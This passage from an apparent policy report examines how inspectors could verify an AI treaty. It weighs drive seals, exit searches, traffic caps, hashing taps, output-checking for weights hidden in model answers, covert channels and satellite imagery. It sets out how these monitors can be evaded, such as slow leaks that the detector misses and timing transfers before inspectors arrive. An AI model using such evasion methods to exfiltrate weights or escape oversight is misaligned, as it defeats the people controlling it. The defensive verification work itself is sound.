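The host can make copying harder by disabling the physical ports on its machines. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) suggests doing this in software, or physically with locks, epoxy or locking cabinets. The guide is written for industrial control systems, but its advice also applies to data centres. Inspectors can check a lock or a seal by looking at it, whereas an administrator can reverse a software setting in seconds, perhaps without leaving any visible sign.

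Locking cabinets would be quickest in a short inspection. The 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example fill 139 racks, so sealing the front and back of every rack would take 278 seals in total. Sealing every port on the 2,500 trays would take thousands. The controls would also have to cover staff workstations that can access the same data, and those workstations may be in another building.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban removable media at level 3, with a few monitored exceptions, and disable unused USB ports. The most sensitive areas in Thiergart and colleagues' standard, called Weight Enclaves, run only software that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed. Someone who connected a drive there would in principle still need an approved program to copy the weights.

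Facilities also need to keep an inventory of their drives. SecurityWeek's summary of the NIST guide says organisations should label and list their portable devices and store them securely. A treaty could extend this to the drives inside servers, so that inspectors could ask to see drives with particular serial numbers, as they would with accelerators.

Some drives would still have to leave for legitimate reasons. The SL5 standard limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave over the network and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. The standard speculates that a company training one model at several sites might exchange updates this way every day. Limiting network transfers could therefore increase the number of drives leaving the site, and inspectors would need a list of expected shipments to tell ordinary couriers from suspicious ones.

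At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require two people for such transfers and a check of the media and its contents before and after each one. The SL5 standard similarly requires two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times, and two to approve sensitive operations on the weights.

All these rules are designed for an organisation that wants to stop a disloyal employee. In a challenge inspection, the organisation itself may be cheating, and under a two-person rule it can order both people to cooperate. The rule would help inspectors only if one of the two were an inspector or someone else the host didn't control. The same goes for locks, since a seal that the host can replace on its own proves very little.

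### When good security destroys evidence

Destroying old drives is normal practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend wiping or destroying any disused storage device that has held sensitive techniques. At level 4, they also want working copies of sensitive data to expire automatically. The SL5 standard suggests that accelerators could erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. These measures make theft harder, but during an inspection they could remove evidence even if nobody intends to cheat.

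A duty to preserve evidence would therefore have to cover automatic deletion, and the two sides would need to agree on how to open machines without triggering an erasure. Suspending the destruction of drives would be a small burden on the host. If a site has 10,000 drives and 1% fail each year, about two would fail during the eight and a half days from notice to the end of the slowest inspection, and these could be kept in a locked box. If a drive had to be destroyed, an inspector could record its serial number and watch the destruction.

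Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend, at level 4, writing security logs and access records to media that nobody can overwrite, which would help inspectors directly. A host could still destroy the media, but if each piece were numbered, the host would have to explain any missing numbers. Writing training logs to such media too would protect some of the most important evidence, provided the host began doing so before the accusation.

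A disputed drive sealed in a locker at the gate is useless as evidence if it is encrypted and the host later destroys the key. The host and the inspectors could split the key, so that each holds a part and neither can read the drive alone. The SL5 standard already suggests split keys for sensitive operations inside a company. Both sides should test the key before sealing the drive. The host could later refuse to use its part, but the inspectors would record the refusal in their report. If the host agreed, both sides could examine the drive in a secure reading room.

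### Privacy, and who does the searching

Searching someone's body is a serious intrusion, and the person searched may have nothing to do with the accusation. Employees can agree to searches in their contracts, but that consent isn't very free if refusing means losing the job. Guards may also encounter religious clothing or medical implants. The SL5 standard lists as an open question whether strict privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow companies to carry out the staff monitoring it calls for.

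It seems reasonable to ask staff to leave their devices outside and walk through a detector, and to have someone of the same sex search their outer clothing if the alarm goes off. Intimate searches of hundreds of people don't seem justified because they would gain little, particularly when the host may have copied the data days earlier.

The host's guards are better placed than inspectors to search people. They speak the language, have some legal authority and can provide both male and female searchers. If a lane needs four people, running it around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 12 inspectors, or 40% of a team of 30. But the guards may take orders from the people under suspicion, who could tell them to let a particular engineer through.

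A mixed arrangement would probably work best, in which the guards search people while an inspector watches. The inspector could also choose extra people for a search once they had reached the lane. To measure how well the screening worked, inspectors could send volunteers through with test cards. If the guards found 6 cards in 20 tests, the estimated detection rate would be 30%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The guards might also try harder during the tests than afterwards.

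Inspectors should go through the same lane when they leave. They will have been close to valuable trade secrets, so the host has good reason to worry about what they carry out. Employees may also object less to a search that the inspectors also go through.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that the host will try to carry out a card during the inspection. If screening with a 27% chance of catching the card finds nothing, their estimate should fall only to about 42%. The high setting in the table would lower it to about 32%, but would require 80 searches every shift.

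Controls inside the building could do more. If they had an 80% chance of revealing the copying, finding no sign of it would lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%. Adding the medium level of screening would lower it to about 13%, if the two methods fail independently. An 80% chance is optimistic for controls that inspectors set up in a few hours, but more plausible for controls that have run under outside supervision for months.

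Neither result applies to a card that left before the inspectors arrived, and the host needs less than two hours to copy a terabyte. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that researchers carry important techniques in their heads, and that these can leak in conversation, which no search will detect.

Screening people is still worthwhile at a few sites with small staffs and permanent controls, where it can catch full-sized drives and discourage employees from trying to smuggle media out. In a short inspection of a large site, inspectors should spend most of their effort on sealing racks and preserving logs. They should not treat exit screening that finds nothing as evidence that no copy has left.

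## How could outbound network traffic be measured and limited?

A host with a fast fibre connection can send a 1-terabyte model file out of the building in a few minutes, without anyone carrying out a memory card. Network traffic is in one way easier to monitor than people, because it passes through a small number of cables and a device can measure all of it day and night. The difficulty is installing the device early enough.

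### Where the fibres leave

A data centre's fibres usually enter underground by two or more separate routes, so that one accidental cut can't disconnect the site. They end in a room where the operator's network meets those of the telephone and internet companies. A single cable may contain hundreds of fibres, many of them unused. Inspectors would have to trace every fibre, find out which ones carry light and seal the rest. A private link to another of the company's data centres is also an exit, even though the data doesn't cross the public internet.

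Traffic is much easier to measure at this edge than inside, because serving customers takes far less of it. According to Baker and colleagues, the connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and those between chips around a terabyte, so a device that stored everything would fill a 1-terabyte drive within seconds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) puts the traffic of a whole pod, a group of racks with perhaps a few hundred accelerators, at under 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second while it answers customers.

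Inspectors could measure four things at the edge.

| Measurement | Does encryption hide it? | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | No | A transfer big enough to contain a model | A busy site may send that much every day |
| Timing | No | A burst of traffic just after notice of an inspection | Backups and software releases cause bursts too |
| Destination | Partly | The next computer to receive the data | The data may travel on from there |
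| Content | Yes | Whether the data is a model | The host has to supply the keys or the original data |

Encryption barely changes a file's size. Compressing model weights first doesn't shrink them much either, because they are generally harder to compress than text. A host can add meaningless data to the traffic, but that only increases the total. Total outbound traffic is therefore an upper limit on how much data has left. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

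Language models write one token at a time, and *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025) describes a way to use the time between tokens to identify which model is answering, even when the traffic is encrypted. This could help inspectors check what kind of service a link carries, though it wouldn't reveal what a large encrypted file contained.

The usefulness of a volume measurement depends on how much traffic the site normally sends. If a facility usually sends 1 terabyte a day, an extra terabyte doubles the total and somebody will notice. At a site that sends 100 terabytes a day, an extra terabyte would be lost in the normal daily variation.

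### How long a terabyte takes

Network speeds are in bits and file sizes in bytes, and a byte is eight bits:

seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

The table applies this to three speeds. The 48 hours run from the minimum notice to the latest time the Convention allows for inspectors to reach an undeclared site. The 156 hours run from that arrival to the end of the slowest inspection.

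| Speed of the link | Time to send 1 terabyte | Most that could leave in 48 hours | Most that could leave in 156 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 2,160 terabytes | 7,020 terabytes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 21.6 terabytes | 70 terabytes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 0.2 terabytes | 0.7 terabytes |

A traffic limit that starts when the inspectors arrive can't contain a finished model, because the host could already have sent it elsewhere. At 100 gigabits a second, the host could have sent more than 2,000 copies by then. Even at 1 gigabit a second, sending one copy would take only an evening.

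A late limit can still protect data that hasn't left the site or doesn't exist yet. The ten petabytes of data in the earlier example would take 9.3 days to send at 100 gigabits a second, so about four fifths of it would not have been sent after 48 hours. If a banned training run were due to finish at hour 60, a limit imposed at hour 36 could keep the finished weights from leaving by cable. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, a 1-terabyte model would not finish transferring before the inspection ended, although a 140-gigabyte one would need only 31 hours.

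Limiting outbound traffic wouldn't prevent remote deletion, because the command to erase a drive comes in from outside. Inspectors would need to control incoming connections too.

### Records, meters, caps and unplugged cables

The quickest option is to ask for the operator's own flow records. Network equipment can log the two addresses in each connection, the start and end times and the number of bytes, without recording the content. Many operators already keep these logs. If no monitoring equipment was installed at the site beforehand, they may be the only evidence of traffic before monitoring began. Logs from earlier weeks also show what normal traffic looks like.

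The host can edit its own traffic logs as easily as a guard can edit a gate log. But the internet provider at the other end of the fibre also counts the traffic, usually for billing or maintenance. If the host records 2 terabytes for one night and the provider records 5, the inspectors can ask about the difference. The comparison is less useful if the government controls both the host and the provider.

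Inspectors could use a sealed meter to measure outbound traffic independently. They could fit a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light in a fibre along a second path, and attach a counter to that path. Such splitters are ordinary products. NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP* advertises them for links from 1 to 400 gigabits a second, with a choice of how much light goes each way. Fitting one requires briefly unplugging the link. The counter could report a single number an hour, which would reveal very little about customers or trade secrets, so this should be one of the easier requests for a host to accept.

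A cap limits outbound traffic as well as measuring it. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, set an outbound limit for their Weight Enclaves and want hardware to enforce it, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. A port that physically can't run faster than 1 gigabit per second is a crude version of such a cap.

The main obstacle to limiting outbound traffic is that customers still need the model's answers. Companies that serve models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). A pod of 500 accelerators, each producing 3,000 tokens a second, would output 48 megabits of plain text a second at four bytes per token. MIRI's estimate for a pod is far higher, presumably because servers add labels and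 formatting to each piece of text. If the operator removed these and capped the pod at 48 megabits a second, a terabyte would take almost two days to leave instead of perhaps half an hour. But 20 such pods, with 10,000 accelerators in total, would need nearly 1 gigabit a second for plain text alone, and a terabyte could leave at that rate in 2.3 hours.

Caps therefore suit a site that trains models or does internal research better than one that serves the public. For their cap, Thiergart and colleagues assume that the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where it isn't. They also suggest saving bandwidth by, for example, removing a model's working notes from its answers or combining results before they leave.

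*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further, proposing that the most capable model send only a few bits in answer to questions from a weaker model, which sits outside the tightest limit and writes the full text for the customer. That would allow a very low cap on the links that matter most, but a company would need a strong reason to make such a large change to a commercial service.

Inspectors could also ask the host to disconnect some links, much as they might ask it to close all gates but one. The obvious ones to disconnect are unused fibres and links that only copy data between company sites. Disconnecting the links that staff use to manage the machines from elsewhere would also prevent them from deleting data remotely. Without spare routes, a single broken cable could take customers offline, so the host might reasonably want to keep a second link ready under seal.

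Part X gives inspectors no right to measure or limit outbound network traffic. An AI agreement would have to grant that right explicitly and specify who pays when a customer loses service for a week.

### What a hash adds

Suppose a meter shows that 3 terabytes left the facility on the night after the notice, and the host says it was a routine backup. To check this, inspectors would need to see what was sent, but a host is unlikely to let them keep a copy of all its traffic in case they need it later. They could keep a hash of the traffic instead.

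A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. *Network Traffic Hashing*, an account by the engineering firm Amodo Design of its own tests, describes three important properties: the same data always produces the same hash, the hash reveals nothing useful about the data, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

An ordinary checksum, which computers use to catch accidental errors, can't be relied on to catch deliberate changes. Amodo Design shows two messages, one transferring 1,000 to Alice and the other 9,000. With a few extra characters at the end of each, both produce the same checksum, so somebody could swap one for the other undetected. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to make such a swap infeasible.

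Inspectors could use hashes in four steps:

1. A network tap computes a hash of each block of outgoing data and sends only the hash to the inspectors.
2. The host keeps the original data, or keeps what it needs to produce exactly the same data again.
3. Days or months later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes and ask for the data behind them.
4. They compute the hashes again. If the results match, the host has produced what it really sent.

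Cryptographers call the first step a commitment. It binds the host to one version of the data before the host knows which parts the inspectors will ask about. If the host later deletes the data or substitutes other data, it fails the check.

The hash has to be long enough that two different packets are unlikely to share one by accident. Networks split data into packets to send it, and a link of 400 gigabits a second can carry about 595 million of the smallest packets every second. At that rate, the formula Amodo Design uses gives an average time to the first accidental match of about nine seconds for a 64-bit hash and more than 1,200 years for a 128-bit hash.

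Storage is a bigger cost, and the host pays for it. A full 100-gigabit-per-second link carries about 1.1 petabytes a day, while a link capped at 10 megabits per second carries at most 108 gigabytes. A strict cap makes it cheap to store all the traffic for later checks.

### A full design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft also from MIRI, describes a complete system built around this idea. The system is meant for an agreement between rival powers such as the United States and China, and its design assumes that each will attack it if it can do so unnoticed. Taps on every network link out of a monitored group of machines would continuously hash all traffic, and the confidential data would stay in the building.

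When inspectors challenge a hash, the host feeds the data into an isolated audit room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each group rebuilds the files from the raw traffic, checks them against the hashes, reruns the AI work to see whether it produces the same output, and then checks whether the work was allowed. Nothing leaves the room unless the groups' results match. If the checks find no problems, the inspectors receive little more than a list of hashes that passed.

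Rerunning AI work exactly is hard because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they are added. Two runs of the same model can therefore produce slightly different results. To make an exact rerun possible, the host would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and how it divided the work among machines. It would also have to log how many requests each machine was processing together, the only one of these that changes from moment to moment.

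Inspectors need to check surprisingly little. If a fraction *p* of the traffic breaks the rules and they check *n* random pieces, their chance of finding at least one bad piece is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking 3,000 pieces of traffic gives a 95% chance of catching a violation that makes up 0.1% of the traffic, however much traffic there is. One terabyte hidden in a day's traffic on a full 100-gigabit-per-second link would be about 0.1%. The calculation assumes that every bad piece checked in the audit room is recognised, which is harder than checking enough pieces.

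If the host can't produce data that matches the hash, it has failed the check outright. If the data matches but the second run gives a different output, the host may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault. Cankaya thinks both sides should test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate them, because an agreement could collapse if every bug counted as cheating. The draft leaves the details of an investigation open, partly because they are political.

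Such a tap would be especially useful in a challenge inspection because it would already be running when the notice arrived. Even for data sent in the first minute, the hash would be beyond the host's control a moment later. Inspectors who arrived two days afterwards could review the records from those two days and ask what every large transfer had been. The Convention has nothing comparable for trucks that leave during the unmonitored period.

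*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related system that records hashes of encrypted traffic. The host then has to show that a permitted computation could have predicted a randomly chosen output from the recorded inputs. The better the prediction, the less other information the output could contain. This test is less strict than requiring an exact match, and it gives a figure for how much information could still be leaking.

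### Is it an answer or a piece of the model?

A meter can't distinguish a terabyte of answers to customers from a terabyte of model weights. A server could even hide weights in normal-looking answers, for instance by writing "begin" for a 0 and "start" for a 1.

Rinberg and colleagues look for hidden data by checking the model's choice of words. A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is, then uses a random number to pick one. A second computer with the same model, prompt and random numbers should nearly always pick the same token. In their experiments, rounding could change the choice for only about 2% of tokens. A server that hides data in its answers has to pick different tokens, and the second computer can find the differences. Checking an answer also takes less computation than generating it, because the second computer can process the finished answer in one pass.

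The paper tests the method on 500 prompts with models of 3 to 30 billion weights. For one of the largest, the method cut the information a server could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. If a site sends about a terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model by hiding it in the answers would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The false alarm rate is less clear, since the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

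Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an alarm that sounded at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous. The alarm went off for every innocent stream of answers and missed every attack by a server that didn't know the random numbers. Between 41% and 87% of innocent answers contained at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of an attack.

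Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score that rises when answers look more suspicious than usual and falls when they don't. They designed it to keep the total chance of a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In simulated streams built from four models' answers, it caught every attack of the same kind after a median of 6 to 14 answers and raised no false alarms.

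It did much worse against a server that knew the random numbers and leaked slowly. In a test of 250 answers, it caught one model leaking 0.026 bits per token but missed another leaking 0.030. Inspectors would have to deal with this harder case, because a cheating host runs the server and would normally know the numbers.

Even so, a site that sends a terabyte of text a day and leaks 0.030 bits per token would need almost three years to leak a one-terabyte model. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, so the method can protect a large model much better than a small secret.

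Output checking also works only for text that a known model wrote in answer to a recorded prompt, so it can't be used to check backups, software downloads or the traffic of customers who rent machines to run something else. A cloud provider might have to put its AI service on one link with full checks and everything else on another with a low cap. The method was designed for a company defending itself, and it depends on a trustworthy checking computer and logs that nobody can alter. Inspectors could not assume either at a suspect's site, so they would need something like Cankaya's audit room.

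### What the host has to fear from a tap

A foreign device on a company's main cable is an obvious way to spy, so the host will want proof that it sends out only hashes.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an earlier research note by Cankaya, suggests also putting a splitter on the tap's own output. The host then receives every bit that the inspectors receive, and can check the hashes by computing them from its own copy of the traffic. The system overview adds a device, controlled by the host, that receives the tap's signal and resends it at regular or random times. This removes anything the tap might have encoded in the timing or in the light itself. The inspectors use another splitter to check that the host's device hasn't changed the hashes.

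With this arrangement, neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya argues that they never could, because nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. A glass splitter has no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same principle inside the tap, where each side's processors check the other's hashes.

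The audit room poses the greater risk to the host, because the inspectors choose the computers that handle the host's weights and customer data there. The system overview accepts that even a few bits leaked from the room could matter. The room would be small, perhaps three racks, so the host could guard it far more closely than a whole data centre.

### Links that nobody tapped

A host might try to bypass a tap by sending data over a hidden cable, a radio link or some other physical signal. MIRI surveyed these channels and concluded that trying to block them all completely would be a mistake. Limiting hidden traffic to a few kilobits a second would be much cheaper and would still protect large models. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years, and sending a terabyte would take about 51 years.

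The proposed defence combines metal enclosures around groups of racks, filters on power lines, sensors, radio jamming and surprise inspections of the hardware. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the machines they protect. This estimate comes from three weeks of desk research and doesn't include the guards and inspectors the plan needs. Nobody has yet tested the whole combination against a determined opponent.

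In a short inspection, the team could do only a small part of this. It could look for undeclared cables, watch the known ones and use a radio receiver to search for strong signals. That might catch a fast link set up in a hurry, but probably not one that engineers had hidden during the building's construction.

### What already works

Other industries have used taps for years. Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, which installed 60 devices to tap and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange, and a probe that about 100 American service providers use for court-ordered interception. These systems show that copying traffic from busy links is routine. But their owners cooperate, and nobody expects a hostile government to tamper with them.

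High-speed hashing has reached the prototype stage. Amodo Design connected an ordinary server with a 32-core processor to a 400-gigabit link and tested several hash functions. Most of the functions kept up with traffic in 1,500-byte packets, a common size, but none kept up with the smallest packets. The firm thought 512-byte packets might need 64 cores. A specialised network processor from NVIDIA, which might have saved space, reached only about 162 gigabits a second.

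A server on every link would take up a lot of room inside a data centre, but there may be only a few links to cover at the edge. Amodo Design considers the newest links, which run at 1.6 terabits a second, difficult for now because suitable hardware is scarce. Smaller custom devices might do better, and the firm plans to try them.

Much of the rest has only been proposed. According to Cankaya, a treaty would need a simple, hard-wired version of the filter that strips hidden signals from traffic, and nobody has built one. Engineers are still testing whether splitters work reliably on the fastest links inside data centres. Researchers also don't know exactly what traffic enters and leaves a typical AI data centre, or how much of it a host could reproduce on request.

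Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the audit room by letting the host show mathematically that it ran a particular model correctly, without revealing the weights or the data. In the best result Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one accelerator. That is far too slow for checking all traffic, but more practical for the few thousand samples that inspectors need.

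### Installing it in time

All the stronger options have to be installed before an accusation is made. Cankaya wants a system that fits existing machines, uses parts already on sale, and costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. It would take weeks or months to install, which is far too slow for an inspection that has already begun. Governments would therefore have to make taps a condition of running a large declared facility, as with a register of accelerators.

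A hidden data centre would have no tap already installed, so inspectors would have to carry in their own equipment. A sensible order would be to ask the host to preserve its flow records as soon as they give notice, get the internet company's traffic figures, and on arrival disconnect every link the site can do without. They could then fit splitters and meters to the remaining links and put a low cap on their traffic. With one server per link, they might also start recording hashes the same day.

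An advance party of two people with a few splitters could reach some sites a day before the rest of the team. This could make a large difference, because at 1 gigabit a second, up to 10.8 terabytes can leave a site each day without a cap. The host could act even sooner, and help its own case, by capping its links when the notice arrives and asking its internet provider to confirm the cap.

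## What can be seen from above before inspectors arrive?

Satellite images are good at showing buildings, roads, cooling equipment and other things that stay in place for days, but they will usually miss a single truck. They are still useful because they can cover the period before anyone has to log departures.

### Satellites need no permission, but flights do

A state controls the airspace over its territory but not the orbits above it, so other states can photograph any site by satellite without its permission. Diplomats call a government's own satellites and similar intelligence systems "national technical means". According to *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023), these were almost the only way to check compliance with arms control treaties until on-site inspections began.

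The Chemical Weapons Convention treats flights differently. If the inspection team asks for aerial access, the inspected state "may provide" it under paragraph 40 of Part X (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), so the state may also refuse. This presumably applies to camera drones too.

The requesting state can give the OPCW its satellite images, since paragraph 4 lets it add any information it considers necessary to its request. The state may not want to share its best images, because they would reveal how much its spy satellites can see. Commercial images avoid this problem. Podvig lists the OPCW among the organisations that already use them for monitoring and verification, but doesn't explain how the OPCW does so. More is public about how the IAEA uses satellite images. It routinely uses them to check what states tell it and to plan inspections, according to *Verification methods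 for international AI agreements* (2024).

The same paper suggests that an AI agreement could include promises not to interfere with satellite observation, like those in the START treaty. Part X has no such promise. A useful version for challenge inspections would forbid the host from covering its loading docks after the notice arrives.

### What current satellites can see

The table shows how large a trailer 13.6 metres long and about 2.5 metres wide would appear in images from several sensors. The figures for SkySat, PlanetScope and ICEYE come from images obtained in 2023 for the Menzingen exercise, and newer satellites may have better resolution.

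| Source of image | Size of one pixel on the ground | Trailer in pixels | Works at night? | Works through cloud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best images Epoch AI uses to count cooling fans | 0.3 m or less | 45 by 8 or more | No | No |
| Planet's SkySat | 0.5 m | 27 by 5 | No | No |
| ICEYE radar | 1 m | 14 by 2 or 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Planet's PlanetScope | 3 m | 5 by 1 | No | No |
| SatVu's HotSat-2 (heat) | 3.5 m | 4 by 1 | Yes | No |
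| Europe's Sentinel-2 (free) | 10 m | 1 or 2 in all | No | No |

A radar satellite sends out radio waves and builds an image from the echoes. The image is harder to interpret than a photograph, so analysts prefer to compare it with a recent photograph of the site. A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off.

Revisit time, the time between chances to photograph a site, matters as much as resolution. It depends on how many satellites a company has and where the site is. SatVu, a British company, told DataCentreNews UK that a future constellation of its thermal satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. The company has launched only two so far, and the first failed in 2023.

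A satellite overhead may also be taking images for another customer. Commercial providers usually settle such conflicts in the week before the images are due, and Podvig found that even customers who pay extra for priority don't normally get a guarantee. A requesting state has an advantage because it decides when to request the inspection and can order the images first.

Price is a smaller obstacle for a government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $2,000 each, an image every three hours for five days would cost $80,000.

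### The chance of catching one truck

Suppose usable images of a site arrive at regular intervals and a truck comes to the loading dock at a random time. The chance that at least one image shows it is:

chance = hours at the dock ÷ hours between usable images

The result can't exceed 100%. The table compares one truck that stays for an hour with 11 trucks that use the dock one after another. Removing 10,000 accelerators in complete racks would take 11 trucks. The last column is for something that stays in place for a week, such as a new gap in a fence.

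| Hours between usable images | One truck, 1 hour | 11 trucks in a row, 11 hours | Change that lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 92% | 100% |
| 24 | 4% | 46% | 100% |
| 72 | 1% | 15% | 100% |

With one usable image a day, the accuser would almost certainly miss a single truck but would have a nearly even chance of seeing part of a large removal. Even infrequent images will show a building or a road, because it will still be there on the next clear day.

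Real conditions are mostly worse than the table assumes. If cloud hides the site half the time, a photograph every six hours is about as useful as one every twelve in clear weather. If the accuser has only daylight photographs, the host can load its trucks at night without being seen from above. Governments also generally know when the other side's military satellites pass over, and can keep the dock empty for those few minutes.

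Hosts can't so easily know who has ordered pictures from commercial satellites. Podvig argues that a host would have to assume that every satellite able to photograph the site will do so, which may deter it from moving anything. This seems plausible for a convoy, but a host with one box of storage drives would probably take the risk.

Even a sharp picture of a truck doesn't show what it is carrying. The images are most useful when inspectors can compare them with something else, such as the exit log.

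### A trial run at Menzingen

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested satellite support for an inspection in March 2023. Inspectors visited a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland, which stood in for a nuclear weapons store, to confirm that no nuclear weapons were there. As in a challenge inspection, the host had advance warning and might have used it to clear the site. Unlike the Convention, the exercise's rules banned vehicles from moving around the site or leaving it once the inspectors had named it.

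The organisers first used images to check the host's site diagram. Google Earth had 16 high-resolution pictures of the site, the oldest from 2009, and the company Maxar had 109 going back to 2001. Analysts found several structures missing from the diagram, and the inspectors arrived prepared to examine them closely. Podvig concludes that such archives make it virtually impossible to hide major past construction.

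Watching for movement was harder. The organisers asked six commercial providers for images in the 44 hours between the notice and the inspectors' planned arrival, and only two could offer suitable times. They obtained four images:

- a radar image at 13.12 on 7 March
- photographs at 13.29 and 13.42 the same day
- a second radar image at 19.56

The first image came 25 hours after the notice, and three of the four were taken within the same half hour. A truck that stopped at the site for one hour at a random time would have had about a 6% chance of being there when at least one was taken. Cloud had covered the site in the days before the inspection, so the radar images may have been the only useful ones, which would lower the chance to about 5%.

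Even so, analysts found what may have been a vehicle driving along an exit ramp. The second radar image took ten seconds to record, and they spotted the possible vehicle by processing the image to pick out moving objects. The ramp was near a building that the host had labelled unsuitable for weapons storage. The inspectors challenged that label when they visited.

Podvig notes that inspectors might not be able to use such a finding during the inspection, but that it would count in the later judgement of whether the host had complied. The finding was lucky, and "possible vehicle" is weak evidence for a serious accusation. The weather was partly bad luck, since the sky cleared the day after the inspection, and a real accuser could have waited for a better forecast.

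### What images reveal about data centres

Large data centres are easier to recognise from above than many weapons sites, because they need so much power and cooling. Analysts at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, look for three things in combination: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they turn the cooling equipment into an estimate of "IT power", the electricity that the computers themselves can use:

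IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The analysts estimate each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

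Most estimates are less precise. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. They think any one estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Judging by equipment specifications, the estimate of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two.

If analysts estimated a facility's power at 100 megawatts from overhead images, the true figure would probably be between 71 and 140. A host could remove a quarter of its accelerators and the rest would still fit the estimate. The images wouldn't show the removal, because the cooling units would still be on the roof.

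Analysts can also misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and so calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre design has no obvious outside fans, yet one data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Images are particularly useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists compared pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The company reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel still looked incomplete in August. Pictures of the floor, taken before the roof goes on, may also show where the rows of racks will stand. Inspectors could later use these to judge whether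 a half-empty hall had ever been full.

Aerial pictures can show whether a company is keeping to its permits. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered plane revealed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A state under inspection, however, could refuse such a flight.

### Finding sites nobody has declared

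Satellites are less useful for finding data centres whose locations are unknown. Epoch AI learns of many sites from news reports and company announcements, then uses satellite images to confirm them. As of 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

Size makes a large difference. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare what satellites could see at three scales:

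| Facility, in H100 accelerators or their equivalent | Approximate power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Possibly only a 12-metre container |

Satellites can reliably find facilities with more than about 10,000 H100s, according to a single analysis that assumes nobody is hiding the site. If a state tried to hide one, satellite searches could not rule out even a facility with 100,000. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its limit at 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to rely on chip tracking and informants to find small clusters.

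### Can heat reveal a shutdown?

A host that stops a banned training run after receiving notice might switch off thousands of accelerators. In principle, a thermal satellite could detect the cooling equipment going cold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that thermal images could identify data centres in use, because these may stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

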